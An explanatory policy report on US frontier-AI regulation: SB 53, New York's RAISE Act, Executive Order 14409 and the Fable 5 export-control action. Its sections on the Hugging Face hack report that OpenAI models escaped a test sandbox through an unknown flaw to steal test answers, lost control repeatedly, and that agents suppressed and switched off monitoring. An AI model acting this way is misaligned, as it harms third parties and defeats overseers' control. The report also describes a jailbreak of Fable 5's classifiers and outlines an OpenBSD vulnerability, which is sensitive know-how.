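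The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down was among the most disputed provisions. Critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to publishing model weights, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But Wiener had already amended the bill so that the requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. Publishers of open weights had more reason to worry about the rule on unreasonable risk, because they would have had to consider what other people might do with a model after retraining it.

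Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He also found it too strict. These objections would require different changes to the bill. If small models are dangerous too, the remedy is a broader law, which the companies lobbying for a veto did not want. Newsom also called for better evidence, which was easier to act on, and he asked a group of academics to supply it.

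### From the veto to SB 53

The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI* reported the group's findings that models' ability to reason had "rapidly improved" since the veto and that, without safeguards, powerful AI could do severe and perhaps irreversible harm. The group's motto was "trust but verify", meaning that companies would design their own safety practices but have to disclose enough for others to check them.

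Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July he added disclosure duties for the largest companies, and he credited the working group in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anthropic endorsed the bill and OpenAI lobbied against it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature then weakened the bill under industry pressure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

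SB 53 was a slow response to the general warnings. It names the same risks as the 2023 statements, but no finding about a particular model prompted it.

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. The model in the European worked example, at 4.5 × 10^25 operations, would fall outside the law. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

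The law's requirements are based on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

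A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and who inside the company is responsible. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

California requires any frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role outsiders played. The company can put all this in its system card, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The leading developers already published system cards, so the law changed their practice less than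 this list of requirements suggests.

**Internal use.** A model can be dangerous before any customer sees it, for example when a company uses it to write its own code. California therefore requires large developers to send confidential summaries of their assessments of this risk to its Office of Emergency Services. The default is every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule.

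Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

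**Whistleblowers.** A company may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel. Late amendments narrowed this group to employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not every report of danger.

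The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's limit of 3%.

SB 53 does not require a developer to let the government test a model, to get anyone's approval, or to wait before releasing it, and it sets no minimum standard for the developer's own testing. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis that developers only have to say "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could meet this part of the law by admitting in its framework that it does very little.

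The law penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Companies made similar promises in Seoul in 2024, but nobody could enforce them. Developers can still rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, in its most recent AI Safety Index, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

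The state also has few ways to find out whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers' tips or the attorney general's suspicions. The campaign group also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough."

The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, sees the same restraint as a strength. It prefers requiring disclosure to requiring approval before release, because rules can then follow demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is a serious argument for a technology that changes this fast, but it depends on the state hearing about those risks, and the law's first year showed that the state might easily not hear about them.

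### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the bill with California's wording, including the $500 million revenue test, and dropped a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

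| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Bans release of a model with unreasonable risk | yes | no | no |
| Yearly outside audit | yes | no | no |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
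| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The penalties in the original bill were ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. A large developer that fails to file the disclosures the new office requires will also owe $1,000 a day.

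The 72-hour deadline is New York's most visible departure from California, and the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), regards it as another separate state standard for companies to meet. The new office may matter more in the long run, because it can write detailed rules and sits inside a department used to supervising banks and insurers. Its officials may be able to fill some gaps in the law without a new statute. California's legislature removed a similar rule-making power from SB 53 before passing it, so the definitions in that law stay as they are until the legislature changes them.

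### The federal order against state AI laws

In November 2025 Trump's allies in Congress tried to add to the annual defence bill a provision overriding state AI laws. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left it out. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order to discourage states from passing laws like the RAISE Act. Hochul signed that act about a week later.

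The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which the department did in January 2026. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The order's example of a bad state law was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with frontier safety.

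A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act depended on whether courts or Congress overrode them or the states backed down. A year later SB 53 was still in force and New York had gone ahead with its amendments. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois had enacted a similar law. Congress had not overridden any of the three, although a draft bill would do so for three years. The different reporting deadlines give some support to the order's claim that state rules form a patchwork. But the three states chose broadly the same approach, and companies can meet most of their duties with the same documents.

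### The hack that California did not have to hear about

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. The models' safety filters were switched off for the test. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service that connected their sandbox to the outside, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its models.

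According to Pho, the state said this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The law's definitions of the four kinds of critical safety incident explain why.

| What the law counts | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury | Nobody stole the models, and nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
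| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable, but the law excludes tests designed to provoke this behaviour |

The exclusion in the last row does not exactly fit OpenAI's test, which was designed to provoke hacking, because the law excludes tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. Still, someone arguing that OpenAI had to report would need to show that the models deceived the company and did not simply find a security gap. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk* (2026).

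The hack would probably have counted as a safety incident under SB 1047. The bill's definition included a covered model acting on its own, in a way its user had not requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. It did not require an injury. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but by September he was saying that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

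A faster deadline alone would not have helped. OpenAI's public disclosure came five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, so a report under the 15-day rule might well have arrived later than the blog post. The state's larger problem was incidents that no outside victim noticed. The attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI after the hack, and the company later admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

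Another disclosure comes closer to what SB 53 covers. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If the agents used deception, and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot tell whether it did, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries, which should be the first official indication of how many reports it receives.

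### A lawsuit under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing his investigation. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, and would keep working with the attorney general.

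The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the practices he objects to, whereas SB 53 provides for a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A nuisance claim also does not depend on the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. However, Bonta must persuade a court that risky testing on a company's own computers can be a public nuisance, and OpenAI will probably contest that.

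No penalty under SB 53 itself had become public by early December. The law's documented use in its first year consisted of published frameworks and release reports, much of which the leading companies had been writing anyway. California relied on a company blog post and subpoenas for the facts about the most serious incident.

### Repairing the law

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law "a critical first step" and see its purpose as producing evidence for later policy. By that standard the reporting threshold is poorly set, because it excluded some of the year's most informative evidence. They argue that California must get enough information about serious incidents, build up the state's capacity to evaluate models and check companies' claims, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials still have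 to decide how detailed a framework must be and how to sort the incident reports they receive.

Contributors to the study now work for both the state and AI developers. Michael Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, giving it some of the expertise it needs. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert group, now works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, now works for OpenAI.

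In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, as well as stronger cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that smaller rivals might struggle to pay for such measures, so the proposal could help OpenAI keep its lead. That is a reason to look carefully at who would have to comply, but the monitoring would still be useful, given that Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did.

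In September Newsom signed one law setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and another creating a state register of AI auditors. He also appointed four experts to suggest further changes. In recommendations published on 18 November, they said the state should set baseline safety standards and require independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

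The experts would also cut the deadline for incident reports to 48 hours and protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). They suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting each company hire its own. Rif Saurous, of the evaluator METR, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. A state-assigned auditor would have less to lose by writing an unwelcome report.

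Much of this was in SB 1047. Newsom maintains that his veto of the bill was right at the time, and Wiener has welcomed him "to the team". On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would let a state agency shut down models in an emergency and lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold alone would not have covered the Hugging Face hack, which injured nobody, but the bill would also make companies report loss-of-control incidents of that kind. The legislature can take it up in January 2027, after Newsom has left office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

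## Claude Mythos Preview and the US executive order of June 2026

California and New York took years to turn general warnings into law, but the federal government moved much faster after a finding about one model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Eight weeks later President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, signed his own order on testing frontier models.

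### What Anthropic disclosed

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that within weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's makers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

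*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers ran the search. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. The researchers then started many copies of the model, each on a different file, with a short prompt that amounted to "find a vulnerability". Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. If it found a flaw, it wrote a report with a working demonstration. A final copy read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones.

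Two comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, show the size of the jump:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source software: crashes at the two mildest of five levels | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source software: full takeover of the program, the highest level | 0 | 10 |

Opus 4.6 needed several hundred attempts to produce its two Firefox exploits. In the other test, each model had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects. Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many mild crashes as the older model, so its advantage was far greater in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability to exploit flaws worried them most. The model could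 turn a flaw into a building block for an attack and combine several blocks into a complete one. People without security skills could use this ability too. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way overnight to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit by morning.

One of the bugs had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can acknowledge a range of bytes. OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could therefore send a start value about 2^31 away from the real one, which overflowed the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare two positions. The start then counted as both below one number and above a higher one, and OpenBSD crashed when it tried to write to a memory location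 that did not exist. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

Outsiders could check only a little of this in April, because software makers had not yet fixed over 99% of the vulnerabilities and publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. For some of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, so that readers could later confirm that it had the document in April. It also hired experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic sent the worst bugs for review first, so that figure may not hold for the thousands of others. But the central claim was sound. The makers of OpenBSD and of FFmpeg, a widely used video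 library, had fixed the bugs that Anthropic described in detail, and Britain's institute found in its own tests that month that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated network attack.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Other companies were improving their models in the same ways, so withholding this one could only delay wider access to that ability.

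### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used that time to give defenders a head start. Its launch partners in Project Glasswing were Apple; the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the network-equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

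By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and repairing the flaws the model found was now the slow part of the work. This limits any scheme that gives defenders early access, because a head start of a few weeks helps only with the flaws that are fixed in that time.

Anthropic began discussing the model with US officials before announcing it. No federal law required the company to tell them about the model, withhold it, or choose its partners carefully. A rival could have put a similar model on sale.

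### The government's reaction, April to June

In April the Treasury and the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs about the model, and the White House held its own meeting on 17 April. At the end of the month, the Office of the National Cyber Director held two more, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. The participants discussed the risks from advanced models, including Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The office was also considering whether to require the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use.

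The White House also tried to influence who could use Mythos Preview. When Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations, officials objected on national security grounds. They also doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both the new organisations and the government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expanded the programme to about 150 new organisations on 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the government.

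On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed similar agreements in 2024, and testing remained voluntary.

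Some officials said publicly that they wanted more than that, and compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", as Gary Marcus had done before the Senate in 2023. But according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the draft order that followed expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days.

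Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited the heads of leading AI companies to the ceremony. It cancelled the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

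That was wrong about the draft's legal effect, since the draft gave nobody the power to block a model. It was more plausible as a worry about what would happen in practice. A company that had agreed to 90 days of government access would have found it awkward to launch early, and three months is a long time when rivals release new models every few weeks. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30.

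### What section 3 says

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending computer networks. For example, it creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 covers frontier models and gave the agencies 60 days to do two things.

They first had to set up a classified process for benchmarking a model's advanced cyber abilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spy agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. There is no compute threshold, and a company cannot run the secret tests on its own model, so it has to ask whether the model is covered. The threshold applies only to hacking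 ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that might escape human control, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks and theft;
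3. work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before companies "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many summaries, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. If a company plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the order allows the government's access to start on 1 September. If the 30 days came before public release, access would start on 2 October, a day after the partners had received the model. The order's wording lets officials test the model before outsiders have it and use the results when they help choose the partners. This is close to what Anthropic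 had done with Mythos Preview, except that the government now gets access first.

The order sets no minimum length for either stage. A developer could give the government three days and the partners a week and still comply with the framework. The order also does not set out what happens if the government finds a model dangerous. If the NSA found that a model could take down a power grid, section 3 would not allow it to extend the 30 days or stop the launch, and subsection (c) rules out reading the section as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". To delay or stop the launch, officials would have to persuade the company or use another law.

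### A framework that only its participants can read

The deadline was 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official did not say what it contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it. Forlini reported that the White House went over the framework on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The White House did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and it remained so in mid-October.

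The order outlines the scheme, but most of the details a developer or foreign government would want are not public. Outsiders do not know how good at hacking a model must be for the scheme to cover it, what a company agrees to when it joins, or what makes a partner trusted. Axios could not establish whether allied governments qualified. That question mattered to Britain in September, when the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had tested them.

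An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). That goes beyond the order's category of covered models, but it makes some sense because the NSA cannot know whether a model passes its threshold without testing it.

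The NSA's larger role came with less public reporting by CAISI. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order does not name CAISI and only requires officials to consult its parent body, NIST. In 2024, the public could read how a model had scored and how easily testers had got past its safeguards a few weeks after its launch. The NSA knows more about hacking than a standards agency does, so the tests may well have improved, but people outside the government now have less evidence to judge them by.

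### Which models the government reviewed

The best-documented government intervention in a release after the order involved GPT-5.6 and came before the framework existed. OpenAI showed officials the model's abilities and its release plans before the launch. The officials asked the company to start with a small group, and on 26 June it released the model only to trusted partners. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, counted about 20 partners and described them as approved by Washington. OpenAI more mildly said it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned open access that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the general release, which followed on 9 July.

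The government's request delayed the public launch by 13 days. No rule required OpenAI to agree, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, so refusing would have looked risky. On 21 July Google said it had let the government see its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Much less has been documented since August. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. A month earlier, the company had paused the model because it triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Before the launch, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities first, followed by more defenders through a programme called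 Daybreak Blue. According to a safety overview by OpenAI, the company also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and tightened its internal monitoring and isolation of the model.

OpenAI delayed and changed Astra's release, and the sequence of access resembles the one in the executive order. But OpenAI described these measures as its own, and the resemblance does not establish that the government asked for them or that Astra went through the framework.

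The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The order does not require the government or the developer to announce a review, its length or its result, so a launch that doesn't mention the framework doesn't show whether the model was reviewed. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. The White House's request about British testing suggests that American agencies expected to examine Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before their release on 22 September, but it is unclear whether they did so under the framework and whether the tests changed anything.

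### Critics and the administration's defence

Some critics thought the scheme was too weak, and others thought it was too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said on the day of the signing that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called voluntarism a "fiction" and feared that officials would use open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including content. The order's text supported Sanders, since a company could ignore section 3 without breaking any law. The launch of GPT-5.6 later that month confirmed part of Thierer's view.

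The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concentrates on the NSA. It objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The order is slightly less clear about who makes the second decision. It seems to have the director choose the threshold, while developers are to "engage the Federal Government" about individual models. In practice, though, it is hard to see who except the NSA would apply a secret NSA threshold.

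The federation suggests that the Pentagon appoint research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to assess the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing the criteria would cost little and reveal nothing about the tests. Appointing the research centres would help less than it seems to, because although they do not depend on AI developers for money, they already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They might catch technical errors, but they would find it awkward to accuse their sponsor of favouring one company over another.

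On 4 August, the day of the White House meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration. The text is in Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff supported action against dangerous models but objected to deciding case by case and in private. They put nine questions and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. Among other things, they wanted to know:

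- what standards and legal powers the administration would use to restrict a model;
- how a company could see the evidence, answer it and appeal;
- how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a truly unacceptable ability;
- whether officials kept records of changes they had informally asked a company to make.

The senators also argued that unpredictable rules would drive customers to Chinese models, but their evidence was thin. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June export controls, and that a company hacked by OpenAI's models in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. The first example concerns export controls, and the refusals in the second came from the American companies' own safeguards. The senators' point about procedure is stronger. A company has no published way to contest an NSA finding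 about its model, and neither Congress nor the public can check whether its competitors got the same treatment.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, takes that last worry further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that a president with a record of punishing critics could secretly delay one company's model while letting a rival's through, or give one political party early access. These abuses are hypothetical. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review.

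The White House defends the order in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The fact sheet contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry", denies that the government picks winners and losers, and points to the clause against licensing. On this account, companies cooperate because they too want defenders to have the best tools first. Project Glasswing gives the argument some support, because Anthropic had already restricted access to its model, in consultation with the government, before there was any order.

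The fact sheet does not explain the secrecy, and the White House declined to discuss it with Axios. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests classified. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on published tasks, and the tasks might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. These reasons do not apply to the rules on timing, appeals or the choice of partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called it "baffling" to regulate such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

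The clause against licensing is also a weaker assurance than the fact sheet implies. It prevents officials from reading section 3 as giving them power to license models, but it does not forbid them to hold up a model under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves each department's existing powers. Section 5 also bars anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer could not sue over a breach of the clause. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers, export controls.

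## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 under export controls

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, his Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of them. The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026 and required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, both released that Tuesday. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

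### Three days on sale

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that had let defenders use Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous hacking help. Requests they blocked went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

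Anthropic had set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. The company distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped it attack the safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. According to several sources who spoke to Fox Business, officials had also told the company that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order.

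Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, got past Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what the researchers had done. A source at Anthropic told Axios that on 12 June the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter arrived later that day.

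The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### How one letter could do this

Export controls normally stop American companies from sending sensitive goods or technical information to particular countries or buyers. They are administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had collected AI developers' reports under Biden's order. The bureau can privately send a single company an "is-informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau has used such letters fairly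 regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

According to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic could apply for a licence through the bureau's ordinary online portal and would face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement would last until the bureau sent another letter.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, relied on two legal grounds:

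- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
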